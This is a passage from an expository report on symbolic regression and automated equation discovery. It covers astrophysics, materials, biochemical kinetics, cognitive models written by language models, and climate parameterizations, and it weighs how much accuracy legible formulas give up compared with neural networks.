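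The formula came from one large simulation, and the researchers tested it on clusters from more than 2,000 other simulations. These varied the make-up of the universe and used two models of processes such as the heating of gas by black holes. The formula still worked, which makes it a good candidate for an empirical law of simulated clusters. Applying it to real clusters requires a further step, because the simulations provide three-dimensional quantities, while telescopes measure clusters projected onto the sky. Bartlett and colleagues cite a follow-up, *The SZ flux-mass (Y-M) relation at low halo masses*, which uses symbolic regression to improve the relation for smaller systems.

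### Black holes and metals

Other searches start from measurements instead of simulations. *Discovery of a Planar Black Hole Mass Scaling Relation for Spiral Galaxies* (2023) relates the mass of a galaxy's central black hole to how tightly the galaxy's spiral arms wind and how fast it rotates, both of which are easier to measure. PySR produced the relation, and a separate program for fitting noisy data then refined the constants. If the relation holds, astronomers could estimate black hole masses in galaxies where they can't measure them directly.

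The sample was only 41 galaxies. Apart from the Milky Way, these were all the spirals in the researchers' collection with the three measurements, so an independent check requires new measurements of black hole masses. The relation is empirical and doesn't explain why a black hole's mass should be connected to spiral arms thousands of light years away.

Engineers have long used empirical formulas, called constitutive laws, to describe how materials deform under force. Xu, Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond empirical models*, searched for new ones with a form of genetic programming. Each candidate formula contains constants that the program fits separately for each material. The program then scores the formula on its average error across materials, so a formula has to work for many of them to score well. Xia and Yao (2026), in *AI“科学家”发现固体材料核心机理*, a Chinese newspaper report from September, say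 that the work later appeared in the journal *Science Advances* and that the materials included oil-extended rubber.

One of the new formulas describes how much stronger a metal becomes when it deforms quickly. The data were 408 measurements of 40 materials, mainly alloy steels, at deformation rates that spanned eight powers of ten. With two constants per material, the formula had a mean squared error of 0.00069, compared with 0.0012 for the best older two-constant formula. These errors seem to have been calculated on the same data that guided the search, which included only about ten measurements per material, so the advantage could be smaller for a steel that wasn't among the 40.

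Another formula describes how metals harden as they stretch. Xu and colleagues chose between the two best candidates, which had almost the same error. They rejected a ratio, which can go to infinity if its denominator reaches zero, and kept a formula that rises quickly and then levels off smoothly, as real metals do. They then multiplied it by the formula described above, a step they did by hand. On ten materials, the combined law had a mean squared error 42 percent lower than the Johnson–Cook model, a standard choice in engineering, though it had five constants per material instead of four. It still deviated somewhat for one high-strength steel at very high rates, so they added a correction by hand.

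The results for lithium are less convincing. The reported errors are small, at 1.86 percent across temperatures and 0.53 percent across deformation rates, but the data covered only five temperatures and four rates. The program first fitted a straight line to the data for each condition, then searched for formulas with up to three fitted constants to describe how the slope and intercept change between conditions. With so few points, such a formula can fit closely even if it is wrong, like the quadratic in the first section. Xu and colleagues suggest that the temperature term may reflect rearrangement of the metal's internal structure, but these data can't test that explanation.

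*woshixuhao/Discovery_of_soild_consititutive* (2026) makes the data and code public, so other groups can check the fits. In *Engineering-Oriented Symbolic Regression* (2026), a language-model agent produced a new constitutive law by combining the Mooney–Rivlin model, a standard description of rubber, with a term for locking, the sharp stiffening of a material near its maximum stretch.

### The radial acceleration relation

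Stars and gas in the outer parts of galaxies orbit faster than the gravity of the visible matter can explain. Most astronomers attribute the difference to dark matter. In a rival theory, Modified Newtonian Dynamics (MOND), Newton's laws fail at very low accelerations.

The radial acceleration relation connects the acceleration that visible matter alone would cause to the acceleration that astronomers observe. MOND predicts that the two are equal at high accelerations. At low ones, it predicts an observed acceleration of √(g₀x), where x is the acceleration due to visible matter and g₀ is a new constant of nature, about 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared. MOND doesn't fix the curve in between, so researchers have proposed several formulas for it by hand. Dark matter allows a wider range of curves, because the relation then depends on how galaxies formed. A search that assumed neither theory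 might therefore provide evidence about whether MOND or dark matter is right.

Desmond and colleagues ran such a search on 2,696 measurements from 147 galaxies. Their exhaustive program tried all 22.4 million formulas of up to nine nodes that it could build from its list of operators, and ranked them by description length. With x in units of 10⁻¹⁰ metres per second squared, three of the formulas are:

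- **a common MOND formula:** x/(1 − e^(−√(x/1.13)))
- **the top-ranked formula:** 0.84(|x − 0.02|^0.38 + x)
- **the seventh-ranked formula:** x + x^0.52 e^(−0.33x), after some rearrangement

The table shows each formula's prediction for the observed acceleration, calculated from the rounded constants above. The measurements run from x = 0.0083 to x = 65, so the last column is far outside the data.

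| Formula | Description length above the best (nats) | x = 65 | x = 1 | x = 0.0083 | x = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common MOND formula | 57.9 | 65 | 1.64 | 0.10 | 0.011 |
| Top-ranked | 0 | 59 | 1.67 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Seventh-ranked | 22.1 | 65 | 1.72 | 0.09 | 0.008 |

A difference of 57.9 nats corresponds to odds of about 10²⁵ to 1, if the measurement errors are described correctly. Yet the top formula is hard to believe, because its predicted acceleration drops sharply at x = 0.02, where the term |x − 0.02|^0.38 is zero. There it is less than visible matter alone would cause, and it rises steeply on either side. Desmond and colleagues found nothing in the data that matches this kink. They attribute it to the limit of nine nodes, since a kink is the simplest way for a short formula to change direction sharply.

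The top six formulas all have such a kink. The seventh doesn't, and a physicist can read it easily. It is the pull of visible matter plus a term that behaves almost like a square root at low accelerations and vanishes at high ones. This is close to what MOND predicts, although the fitted exponent of 0.52 is more than nine standard errors away from 0.5.

Desmond and colleagues checked whether the data count against the usual MOND formulas, which many others beat, by running the same search on artificial data made with MOND. In the first test, described in an earlier section, they generated the data from the common formula in the table. That formula ranked below 15 others, but it was only 6.3 nats behind the best, compared with 57.9 in the real data.

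The second test added the external field effect, which many versions of MOND predict: the gravity of a galaxy's surroundings changes the motions inside it. This time the common formula was 53.2 nats behind the best, almost as far as in the real data. We should therefore expect a gap of roughly that size if MOND is true and this effect exists, so the ranking isn't good evidence against the theory.

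The second test also showed that description length can strongly favour a simple approximation over a complicated true formula. The formula that generated the data has 59 nodes, and it scored 130 nats worse than the nine-node formula √(x² + 2x) − 0.06.

The real data aren't a success for MOND either, because every formula fitted both sets of artificial data far better than it fitted the real galaxies. Galaxies may be too messy for any single formula, as we would expect with dark matter, or the artificial data may have been too simple. For example, they didn't include the way an error in a galaxy's estimated stellar mass affects all of its points together.

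The search couldn't confirm Newton's law at high accelerations. The top formula approaches 0.84x there instead of x, which would mean that visible matter pulls 16 percent less strongly than Newton's law predicts. But in the first artificial dataset, where the correct limit was exactly x, most of the best formulas with the right slope approached 0.64x. The measurements evidently don't extend to high enough accelerations to determine whether the law holds.

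Desmond and colleagues conclude that these data can neither establish nor rule out a law of gravity of this kind. Their search found formulas that fit the data very well, but choosing between possible laws requires measurements at accelerations the data don't cover. Measurements of how galaxies bend light can reach lower accelerations, and the early ones seemed to support MOND's square-root relation. Some dwarf galaxies seemed instead to show the acceleration levelling off. Desmond cites a 2024 study that combines the bending of light with the motions in galaxies, the kind of extended dataset needed to choose between the laws.

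The program ranked the formulas without a theory of gravity, but people chose the two variables, the operators and the assumed masses of the stars. They also thought of running the search on artificial data. Without that step, the result would have looked like strong evidence against the standard formulas.

The same check would be useful for Tariq Yasin's work on how dark matter is distributed in galaxy clusters. *Symbolic regression in the physical sciences*, the programme of a Royal Society meeting held in April 2025, includes a talk in which Yasin reports formulas with far better description lengths than the ones astronomers currently favour. The galaxy example shows that a wrong formula can also outperform the alternatives by a wide margin.

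### Formulas that replace simulations

An emulator is much easier to find than a law, because it has to be accurate only where people will use it. For example, the exact period of a pendulum with a large swing requires an integral that has no elementary formula, but multiplying the small-swing period by 1 + θ²/16, where θ is the largest angle in radians, gives a good approximation. Someone building a clock can use this formula safely, since the result is only 0.03 percent too short for a swing of 30 degrees to each side, but it is 2.2 percent too short at 90 degrees and 36 percent too short at 170 degrees.

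Emulating a simulation avoids many of the difficulties of the previous example. Researchers can run the simulation wherever they need more data, its output usually has little or no noise, and they can measure the emulator's error directly by comparing it with the simulation.

In cosmology, symbolic regression is often applied to the matter power spectrum, which describes how strongly matter clumps together at different scales. Cosmologists must recalculate it for every combination of properties a universe might have, such as matter density, so they often use neural networks, called emulators, to approximate it quickly. Bartlett and colleagues report that symbolic formulas presented at the Royal Society meeting were far more effective than current neural emulators. They give no figures for error or speed, so it is unclear how large the advantage is or whether it applies to both accuracy and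 speed.

Formulas have practical advantages over equally accurate neural networks. A researcher can copy a formula into any programming language, run it on modest hardware, and see from its terms which inputs matter most. At the same meeting, Steven Abel described formulas for a proposed extension of the standard theory of particle physics. They give measurable quantities directly from the theory's basic constants, replacing a long chain of difficult calculations. This makes it easier to search for versions of the theory that agree with experiment. However, the formulas also reproduce any mistakes in the theory.

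### Where new laws are most likely

Bartlett and colleagues, who organised the meeting, think discoveries are most likely in emergent phenomena. These are regularities that arise when many parts interact, and they are often impractical to derive even from known laws for the parts. Examples they give include galaxy formation, superconductivity and the behaviour of materials. The cluster formula and the steel formulas describe regularities of this kind. The organisers are more doubtful that symbolic regression will find laws as fundamental as general relativity or quantum mechanics, because many such laws may already be known.

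That reason isn't very strong, because nobody knows what dark matter is. The supply of data may be a better reason. Engineers can check a formula for steel by testing another steel, and cosmologists can run another simulation. But when fundamental laws are in question, the decisive measurements are often the hardest to make, such as those at the lowest accelerations in galaxies.

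## Results in systems biology and neuroscience

Living systems are harder to study with equation discovery than planets or simulated universes. Data are often scarce and noisy. The lynx and hare records used to test SINDy, for example, contain only 21 yearly time points. Biologists often can't measure every variable that matters, and hiding one of three variables stopped SINDy from reproducing a chemical oscillation. Individuals also vary, so two people may learn by the same rule but at different speeds, and some constants in a law of learning must differ between them. Biological rates often level off as concentrations rise, which short sums of simple terms describe badly.

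### Three kinds of rate law

Models of biochemical reactions mostly use three rate laws. In **mass action**, the rate is proportional to the concentrations of the reacting substances multiplied together. If one molecule of A combines with one of B, the rate is kAB, where k is a constant. If a substance with concentration x breaks down by itself, the rate is kx.

**Michaelis–Menten kinetics** describes reactions that depend on an enzyme. The enzyme can process only so many molecules at once, so the rate approaches a maximum, V:

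v = Vx/(K + x)

K is the concentration at which the reaction runs at half its maximum rate.

**Hill kinetics** describes switch-like behaviour, such as a protein that activates a gene only above a certain concentration:

v = Vxⁿ/(Kⁿ + xⁿ)

A larger n makes the switch sharper, and n = 1 gives the Michaelis–Menten formula. For a substance that slows a reaction, Kⁿ replaces xⁿ in the numerator. The table compares the three laws when k, V and K are all 1 and n is 4.

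| Concentration, x | Mass action | Michaelis–Menten | Hill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.91 | 1.00 |

The mass action and Michaelis–Menten rate laws are nearly the same at low concentrations, and the Michaelis–Menten and Hill laws are both nearly constant at high ones. A program can distinguish these laws only if the concentration varies enough during the experiment.

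### SysBio-SR: good predictions from wrong reactions

*SysBio-SR* tests whether programs can recover rate laws from simulations of 198 published models of processes such as metabolism and cell division. The models have up to five variables. In 95 of them, every reaction follows mass action; 66 include Michaelis–Menten or Hill terms, and 37 have more complicated rate laws. For each model, a program receives one noise-free trajectory that gives every variable at 512 times, which is better data than most laboratories could collect.

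The first test starts the recovered equations from a new initial state and compares their predictions with the true trajectory. Its score is again R², but negative scores and failed simulations count as zero. The second test leaves out the 37 most complicated models and compares the recovered reactions with the true ones. A reaction matches if it has the right substances and type of rate law, even if its constants differ. The score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of proposed reaction terms that are correct and the share of true terms found.

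In a model of influenza in mice, the best program proposed five terms, all correct, but missed a sixth, the growth of healthy cells. Its precision was therefore 1, its recall was 5/6 and its F1 score was 0.91. Its predictions were still almost perfect.

The table shows nine of the 11 methods. Only three of them return reactions that the benchmark can score.

| Method | R² from a new initial state | Models with R² of at least 0.9 | F1 for reactions |
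|---|---|---|---|
| KineSelect | 0.508 | 37% | 0.447 |
| SISR | 0.426 | 33% | 0.391 |
| FFX | 0.367 | 22% | – |
| SINDy-PI | 0.310 | 27% | – |
| PySR | 0.233 | 18% | – |
| LLM-SR | 0.222 | 18% | – |
| Reactive SINDy | 0.142 | 9% | 0.292 |
| ODEFormer | 0.136 | 6% | – |
| SINDy | 0.033 | 3% | – |

KineSelect, SISR and Reactive SINDy search for whole reactions instead of separate terms. Ordinary SINDy fits each equation independently, so if A turns into B, it could give the loss of A a different rate from the gain of B. Searching over reactions rules this out. KineSelect evolves sets of reactions, specifying what each reaction consumes and produces and whether another substance regulates it. It then fits several possible rate laws for all the reactions together, keeps the law with the most weight for each reaction, and chooses a final set of reactions by balancing fit against simplicity.

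The same researchers designed the benchmark and KineSelect, and they mostly ran the competing methods with default settings, which probably explains some of the low scores. SINDy scored only 0.018 on the mass-action models, even though it was built to find sums of simple products like these. PySR's results also varied greatly between runs. On the 37 most complicated models, its fit to the original trajectories averaged 0.482 over four runs, three times the figure in the main results. The ranking of the general-purpose methods is therefore less reliable than the comparison of predictions with reactions.

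#### Why prediction is a poor guide

KineSelect predicted 65 of the 161 models in the second test with an R² of at least 0.9, but its F1 was below 0.5 for 18 of those 65. KineSelect and SISR both predicted one model, of a zombie epidemic, perfectly, but KineSelect's F1 was 0.92 and SISR's was 0.43.

In a one-variable model of the cell cycle, a protein forms at a constant rate and its breakdown switches on steeply, with a Hill exponent of 8. KineSelect returned an equation with a constant, plus a multiple of the protein level x, minus a multiple of x². This equation predicted the new trajectory with an R² of 0.993, but its middle term means that the protein speeds up its own production, which doesn't happen in the true model. A biologist who believed the equation might look for a feedback loop that doesn't exist.

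Choosing equations for their fit can improve prediction but make the equations a worse guide to mechanism. When KineSelect took the simplest candidate within 5 percent of the best fit, its R² on new trajectories was 0.598 and its F1 was 0.323. Its usual rule, which gives more weight to simplicity, chose from the same candidates and lowered R² to 0.508 but raised F1 to 0.447. This rule also accounts for much of KineSelect's lead over SISR in F1. Over four runs, applying it to SISR's candidates closed almost two-thirds of the gap.

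KineSelect's F1 was 0.503 for mass-action terms, but only 0.059 for Michaelis–Menten and 0.025 for Hill terms. The other two methods scored zero on Michaelis–Menten and Hill terms because they couldn't express them. The precision and recall figures imply that KineSelect proposed nearly 300 Michaelis–Menten terms, 10 of which were among the 47 true ones. It found only about 5 of the 163 Hill terms.

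Part of the reason is that KineSelect tries only two values of K for each substance. Only 28 percent of the true values were within a factor of two of either one, and a correct law with a badly wrong K may fit worse than an incorrect law. Trying more values might help, but it would also give the program more ways to fit the data with false terms.

Noise reduced the scores further. The percentages in this table are relative to how much each variable normally varies over time.

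| Noise | KineSelect, R² | SISR, R² | KineSelect, F1 | SISR, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.508 | 0.426 | 0.447 | 0.391 |
| 1% | 0.485 | 0.407 | 0.426 | 0.378 |
| 5% | 0.421 | 0.410 | 0.344 | 0.350 |
| 10% | 0.383 | 0.363 | 0.306 | 0.317 |

At 5 percent noise, which would be modest for many biological measurements, KineSelect's richer set of rate laws no longer helped it find the right reactions. SINDy-PI was far more sensitive to noise, and its R² fell from 0.310 to 0.091 at only 0.1 percent.

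These scores may understate what a laboratory could achieve, because a single trajectory can be consistent with several mechanisms. An experimenter could start the system from several states, and the benchmark's designers suggest testing whether fitting the resulting trajectories together improves recovery. But real systems often have far more than five variables. The Tsinghua group behind SRHarness has developed ND², a neural symbolic regression method for network dynamics, which 机器之心 reports was published in *Nature Computational Science*.

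### Programs that model choices

Experiments on learning provide larger sets of real measurements, because one person or animal can make hundreds of choices. In a bandit task, named after the slot machine, a subject repeatedly chooses between options whose rewards vary. A standard model assumes that the subject keeps a value Q for each option and updates it after each reward r:

new Q = Q + α(r − Q)

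The learning rate α differs between individuals. If an option's value Q is 0.5, α is 0.2 and the reward is 1, the new value is 0.6. The subject then tends to choose options with higher values.

Ordinary symbolic regression can't be applied directly because nobody can observe Q, and the data contain only choices and rewards. A discovery method must infer the number of hidden quantities, how each one changes and how they lead to a choice. A short computer program with its own memory can express such a theory.

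*Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write and revise programs of this kind in an evolutionary search. The programs predicted the choices of humans, rats and flies better than the best hand-built model for each species, but they still missed some of the structure in the behaviour. An earlier account of the rat experiments, *Automated Discovery of Interpretable Cognitive Programs underlying Reward-guided behavior* (Castro Rivadeneira, Stachenfeld and colleagues, 2025), reported that a simple neural network did significantly better than both the discovered programs and the hand-built models.

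An overlapping team largely closed this gap the next year with a system called DataDIVER. Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning*, applied it to five datasets from humans, monkeys, rats and flies. It works as follows:

1. A language model edits a population of programs over 100,000 steps. Each program receives the last choice, the last reward and its own memory, and returns a probability for each possible next choice.
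2. An optimiser fits each program's constants to each subject on half of that subject's sessions and tests them on the other half. Each fly had only one session, so the flies share constants.
3. A second search simplifies the best programs. Three versions of this search must keep at least 50, 75 or 90 percent of the improvement over the hand-built model.
4. Another language model rewrites the simplified programs for clarity, and an automatic check confirms that they still give the same outputs.

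The team kept half of the subjects out of the search and used them for the final comparison.

The score is the geometric mean of the probabilities that a program gave to the choices subjects made. Small differences matter because they multiply over many choices. If one program scores 65 percent and another 65.5 percent, the second makes a sequence of 1,000 choices about 2,000 times as probable. The table shows the lead of the most accurate programs in percentage points.

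| Dataset | Lead over the hand-built model | Lead over a recurrent neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, four options | 5.8 | −0.9 |
| Rats, two options | 0.50 | no significant difference |
| Flies, two odours | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Monkeys, three images | 0.47 | 1.0 |
| Rats, two-step task | 1.4 | 0.17 |

A recurrent network has a memory that it updates after each trial, so it is a natural black-box comparison. The programs' large lead over the network in monkeys is weak evidence for the programs, because the network did worse there than even the hand-built model, probably for lack of data. Across the five datasets, the programs and networks performed about equally well. In simulations, the programs also reproduced how real subjects respond to past rewards, while the hand-built models failed to reproduce many of these patterns.

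#### How readable are the programs?

The most accurate programs are hard to read. Kasenberg and colleagues measured complexity by Halstead effort, which estimates how much work a programmer would need to understand some code:

effort = (n₁/2) × (N₂/n₂) × (N₁ + N₂) log₂(n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of different operators and operands (variables and constants), and N₁ and N₂ are the total numbers of times they are used. Ignoring brackets, the standard update q = q + a(r − q) has an effort of about 84. The simpler rule q = r, which replaces the old value with the latest reward, has an effort of about 2.4.

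The most accurate programs had almost 13 times the effort of the hand-built models, and the researchers describe them as repetitive and overwhelmingly long. The simplest versions had 59 percent of the hand-built models' effort, and most programs at every level of simplification predicted significantly better than those models. The researchers found the simplest programs easy to understand and the middle ones understandable with a moderate amount of work, but they often could not fully understand the programs that had to keep 90 percent of the improvement. These are experts' judgements of their own system, not results from a test with other readers.

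People can misinterpret even a readable program. When the researchers first read the programs for the human data, the chosen option's value seemed to follow the standard gradual update. They automatically removed parts of the programs to see which mattered, and found that overwriting the old value with the latest reward also worked. They also manually combined the main ideas for each dataset into a single program, so people did a good deal of the interpretation.

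#### New patterns in old data

In the program for the human data, each new reward overwrites the chosen option's value, while the values of the other options drift towards the average of recent rewards. Suppose someone chooses A twice and gets 80 points, then 20. In the standard model, the 80 still raises the value of A. In the discovered program, A is now worth 20, but the 80 has raised the values of the other options. The program therefore predicts that the latest reward encourages people to repeat a choice, while earlier rewards encourage them to switch. Kasenberg and colleagues looked for this pattern in the data and found it.

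Two of the programs contained another unusual rule, in which the habit of repeating an option can vanish after a single different choice. In standard models, people are more likely to return to an option if they chose it many times in a row. The new rule predicts that, beyond a certain length, a longer run makes a return less likely, and the data matched this prediction.

In the monkey experiment, a new image sometimes replaced a familiar one. Earlier models added a novelty bonus to the image's expected reward, so curiosity had to fade at the same rate as other rewards. Eight of nine programs stored novelty separately, which better matched the monkeys' strong initial interest in new images. For rats, the programs contained several learning systems that influenced one another, unlike the independent systems in the hand-built model. The best programs for flies changed the learning rate according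 to how often the fly had recently chosen an odour.

The researchers tested the predictions about human behaviour on the same datasets they had used to find the programs. Because the programs were selected to fit these data, they would be expected to reproduce some real patterns in them. The tests are still useful because standard models predict different patterns. But the tests support the programs more as descriptions of behaviour than as accounts of what happens in the brain.

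Other researchers have used different methods to find readable models of behaviour. Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025), in *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, found that networks with only one to four units, which may be small enough to study directly, often outperformed classical cognitive models. *Automated Discovery of Sparse and Interpretable Cognitive Equations* also uses recurrent networks, but to find short equations. *Data driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans* applies equation discovery to human learning from reward.

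#### Programs that look ahead

If a program written by a language model has access to the whole record of an experiment, it can fit the data by using a later reward to predict an earlier choice. It would then score well but couldn't describe how anyone decides.

*Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) presents DisCo, a system that guards against programs using later trials to predict earlier ones. It changes the data after a randomly chosen trial and rejects a program if its prediction for that trial changes. It also forbids programs from using the choice they must predict, and from counting backwards from the end of a list, since in Python that could give the first prediction access to the last trial. Without these checks, the programs tended to violate the constraints, and their constants were less consistently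 related to independent psychological measures.

DisCo also looks for redundant constants. If two constants rise and fall together across people, the data may not determine them separately. If a constant is nearly the same for everyone, it captures little about individual differences. In either case, DisCo prompts the language model to simplify the program, and keeps the new version if it fits about as well.

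Kwon and colleagues tested DisCo on planning, learning and memory tasks with 548, 386 and 1,358 participants. They scored programs by the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises both prediction errors and extra constants. On average, DisCo scored better than the hand-built models in all three tasks, although the hand-built planning models were simplified versions of published ones and so easier to beat.

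Starting DisCo from an accepted theory didn't always help, apparently because a familiar theory can limit the search as well as guide it. In the memory task, where lower scores are better, DisCo averaged 52.0 when it started from a null model and 56.0 when it started from the hand-built model, which itself scored 61.8. Starting from the null model also gave better results in the learning task, but worse results in the planning task.

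#### Testing a mechanism

Kasenberg and colleagues describe their programs as hypotheses that may not match the brain's mechanisms. To test them, they propose new behavioural experiments, neural recordings and experiments that disturb particular brain regions. The monkey programs, for example, suggest that separate neural signals represent novelty and expected reward. If so, disturbing the novelty signal should reduce a monkey's interest in new images without affecting what it has learned about familiar ones.

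A laboratory experiment supported a genetics hypothesis generated by influence-guided symbolic regression. This is stronger evidence than a new pattern in old data, because the experiment could have contradicted the hypothesis.

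## What legibility costs in accuracy, and fields that may have no compact law

DataDIVER's most accurate programs, like some of the accurate formulas in SRBench, were too long to read easily. Measuring how much accuracy is lost by keeping a formula short enough to read requires comparing a short formula with a black-box model fitted to the same data.

### Cloud cover in climate models

Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells, typically 50 to 100 kilometres wide. Individual clouds are much smaller, so a model needs a rule, called a parameterization, that estimates how much of each cell is cloudy from averages such as humidity and temperature. Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2023), in *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, searched for a better rule. They took two 40-day simulations with cells about 2.5 kilometres wide, averaged the results over cells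 about 80 kilometres wide, and fitted models ranging from linear ones to neural networks. The table gives typical errors on data kept out of the fitting, calculated as the square root of the mean squared error, in percentage points of cloud cover.

| Model | Inputs | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best linear model | 10 | 250 | 15.8 |
| Best polynomial | up to 10 terms | 191 | 13.8 |
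| Chosen formula | 5 | 104 | 10.2 |
| Neural network, same inputs as the formula | 5 | about 66 | 8.1 |
| Neural network | 10 | 35 | 5.9 |
| Neural network | 24 | 31 | 5.5 |

The error of the five-input network follows from its R² of 0.962.

Grundner and colleagues measured complexity by the number of fitted constants. Their Pareto front starts with an existing formula that has two constants, continues through polynomials and three formulas from symbolic regression, and ends with neural networks. From about 600 candidates, they chose a PySR formula that was accurate, readable and mostly consistent with physical constraints. With rounded constants, it gives the cloudy fraction of a cell as

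0.444 + 1.16h − 0.0145t + 2.03h² + 0.00066ht² + 0.2g²(g + 3) − 1/(w/1.16 + i/0.31 + 1.06)

Here h is the relative humidity minus its average of 0.6025, t is the temperature minus its average of 257 kelvin, and g is the change in relative humidity per kilometre of height. The variables w and i are the milligrams of cloud water and ice per kilogram of air. Results below 0 count as 0, those above 1 count as 1, and a cell without water or ice has no cloud.

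For a cell with 70 percent humidity, average temperature, 10 milligrams of cloud water and no ice, the formula gives 47 percent cloud cover if humidity doesn't change with height. If humidity instead falls by 20 percentage points per 100 metres, g is −2, the term containing g adds 0.8, and the formula gives complete cloud cover. Grundner and colleagues linked this term to marine stratocumulus, low sheets of cloud that coarse climate models tend to miss.

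The formula has about 45 nodes. *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) suggests that formulas with more than roughly 10 or 20 nodes may be hard to read. This formula is easier to follow than its length implies, because it is a sum with separate parts for the effects of humidity and temperature, of the change with height, and of water and ice.

The typical error of the 24-input network is little more than half that of the formula, but this is partly because the network has more inputs. When it has only the formula's five inputs, about half of the gap in squared error remains. The extra inputs account for the other half, which partly reflects a limit of the search program, since PySR uses only five or six inputs. However, a formula with 24 inputs would be hard to read anyway.

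The researchers also moved their models to ERA5, a record of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. None worked well without refitting, because ERA5 contains quite different amounts of cloud water and ice. The formula needed very little data to adapt. After refitting on one column of cells at one moment, it had a median squared error of 148, compared with 200 for the best networks. With 100 columns and every available time, the errors were about 62 for the formula and 29 for the five-input network. On ERA5 the researchers could drop the term containing g without losing accuracy, so the stratocumulus explanation may not hold beyond the original simulations.

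Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model*, put the formula into the ICON climate model. The simulated radiation was at first far from the observations, so they automatically retuned 24 of the model's constants. The error in average cloud cover was then 15 percent lower than with the old rule, which they had also tuned automatically, and 76 percent lower over the Southern Ocean. Over Canada and Greenland, where the old rule already gave too much cloud, the formula gave even more. These results are good evidence that the formula is useful, but because they compare it with the old rule, they don't show how much accuracy a climate model loses by using the formula instead of a network.

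### Ocean eddies

Ocean models have a similar problem with eddies, which are 10 to 100 kilometres across and transport heat and energy. *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of Ocean Mesoscale Closures* (Zanna and Bolton, 2020) fitted an equation, found by sparse regression, and a neural network to the same simulation. With three terms for each direction, the equation explained 51 to 56 percent of the variance in the eddies' effect on the currents. Six more terms would have raised this to as much as 80 percent.

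The network did better than the equation when each ran inside a coarse ocean model. It brought the kinetic energy to within about 5 percent of the value in a high-resolution simulation, while the equation closed only about half of the gap between the coarse and high-resolution values. The equation also made the simulation unstable until Zanna and Bolton halved its strength, and they had to weaken the network too, but by less.

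Later work complicates this result. Grundner and colleagues describe a newer equation that performed about as well as neural networks and generalised better, but needed high-order derivatives that a climate model may be unable to compute. Networks can generalise well too. Perezhogin, Adcroft and Zanna (2025), in *Generalizable neural-network parameterization of mesoscale eddies in idealized and global ocean models*, trained two networks on a grid with a spacing of 0.9 degrees, where both had an R² of 0.81. On a 0.4-degree grid, the ordinary network's predictions were far too large and its R² was −2.71, much worse than always predicting the average. The other network scored 0.87. It had the form

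eddy flux = Δ²|X|² × network(X/|X|)

where Δ is the grid spacing, X is a list of velocity gradients and |X| is their overall size. The units balance, and halving the spacing while the gradients stay the same divides the flux by four. A simple piece of physics therefore gave the network much of the generalisation that people often expect only from equations, without making it readable.

When Perezhogin and colleagues gave their network the gradients at a single point, its output correlated highly with that of Zanna and Bolton's equation. Adding the eight neighbouring points improved the network's accuracy, so, as with clouds, some of its advantage came from having more inputs. In a global ocean model, the network performed about as well as an existing hand-designed formula.

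### Nuclear collisions and patients

A legible formula can lose little accuracy when a few inputs determine a smooth output. *Symbolic Regression for Interpretable Emulation of Proton Collective Flow* (2026) compares formulas with a deep network as emulators for simulations of colliding nuclei. The outputs depended on two inputs, and the formulas were not substantially less accurate than the network, though their accuracy varied more between runs.

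Clinical records have many more inputs. In *A flexible symbolic regression method for constructing interpretable clinical prediction models* (2023), La Cava and colleagues searched the records of 1,200 patients for formulas that identify certain kinds of high blood pressure. Their formula for treatment-resistant high blood pressure used six features. It found 62 percent of the patients with the condition, and 70 percent of the patients it flagged had it. The formulas were at least as accurate as other potentially readable models and no more than a third of their size. This is a good reason to choose symbolic regression over other readable methods, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost by requiring a readable model.

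### Do complex systems need complex models?

Leo Breiman's *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) makes the classic case for accuracy. Many statisticians assumed that a simple process had produced their data and then interpreted its fitted constants. Breiman objected that if the simple model predicts badly, those interpretations describe the model and not nature. In data on 155 hepatitis patients, logistic regression, a standard readable model, mispredicted whether the patient survived in 17.4 percent of cases. A random forest was wrong in 12.3 percent, and it also identified different measurements as important. On this view, scientists can learn more from an accurate black box than from a readable model that is wrong.

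Halevy, Norvig and Pereira argued in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data* (2009) that some subjects may have no elegant theory. Their main example was language. Even an incomplete grammar of English runs to more than 1,700 pages. They recommended accepting this complexity and learning from very large amounts of data. The success of large language models has made their argument much stronger.

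Cynthia Rudin takes the opposite view in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), arguing that people often assume a trade-off between accuracy and readability without testing for one. When the data are tables with meaningful columns, careful work on a readable model often removes the difference in accuracy, partly because people can see the model's mistakes and correct the data. For example, a short list of rules based on age, sex and number of previous offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use.

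Breiman and Rudin disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest, because both want to test models on their predictions. Rudin seems right that researchers should measure how much accuracy a legible model loses in each case. For clouds, however, the measured loss was substantial. A list of rules that predicts rearrest isn't a law in this report's sense, so Rudin's examples are better evidence for readable predictors than for compact theories.

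Protein structure and weather forecasting are the strongest cases for large learned models. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many protein structures about as accurately as experiments determine them, and nobody knows a short formula that does the same. In 2023, DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading physics-based weather forecast on about 90 percent of 1,380 measures. The European weather centre began running its own learned model alongside its physics-based one in February 2025.

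Weather does have compact laws, though. Physics-based forecasts solve the equations for moving air, heat and moisture, and those equations also helped produce ERA5, the data GraphCast learned from. GraphCast's lead shows only that a network can be a better way to get a forecast. The forces between a protein's atoms also follow known physics, but we lack a short way to calculate the folded shape from the sequence of amino acids. If the shape depends on each of 100 amino acids, a formula that names them separately needs at least 199 nodes, so a legible formula would have to apply one simple rule repeatedly along the chain.

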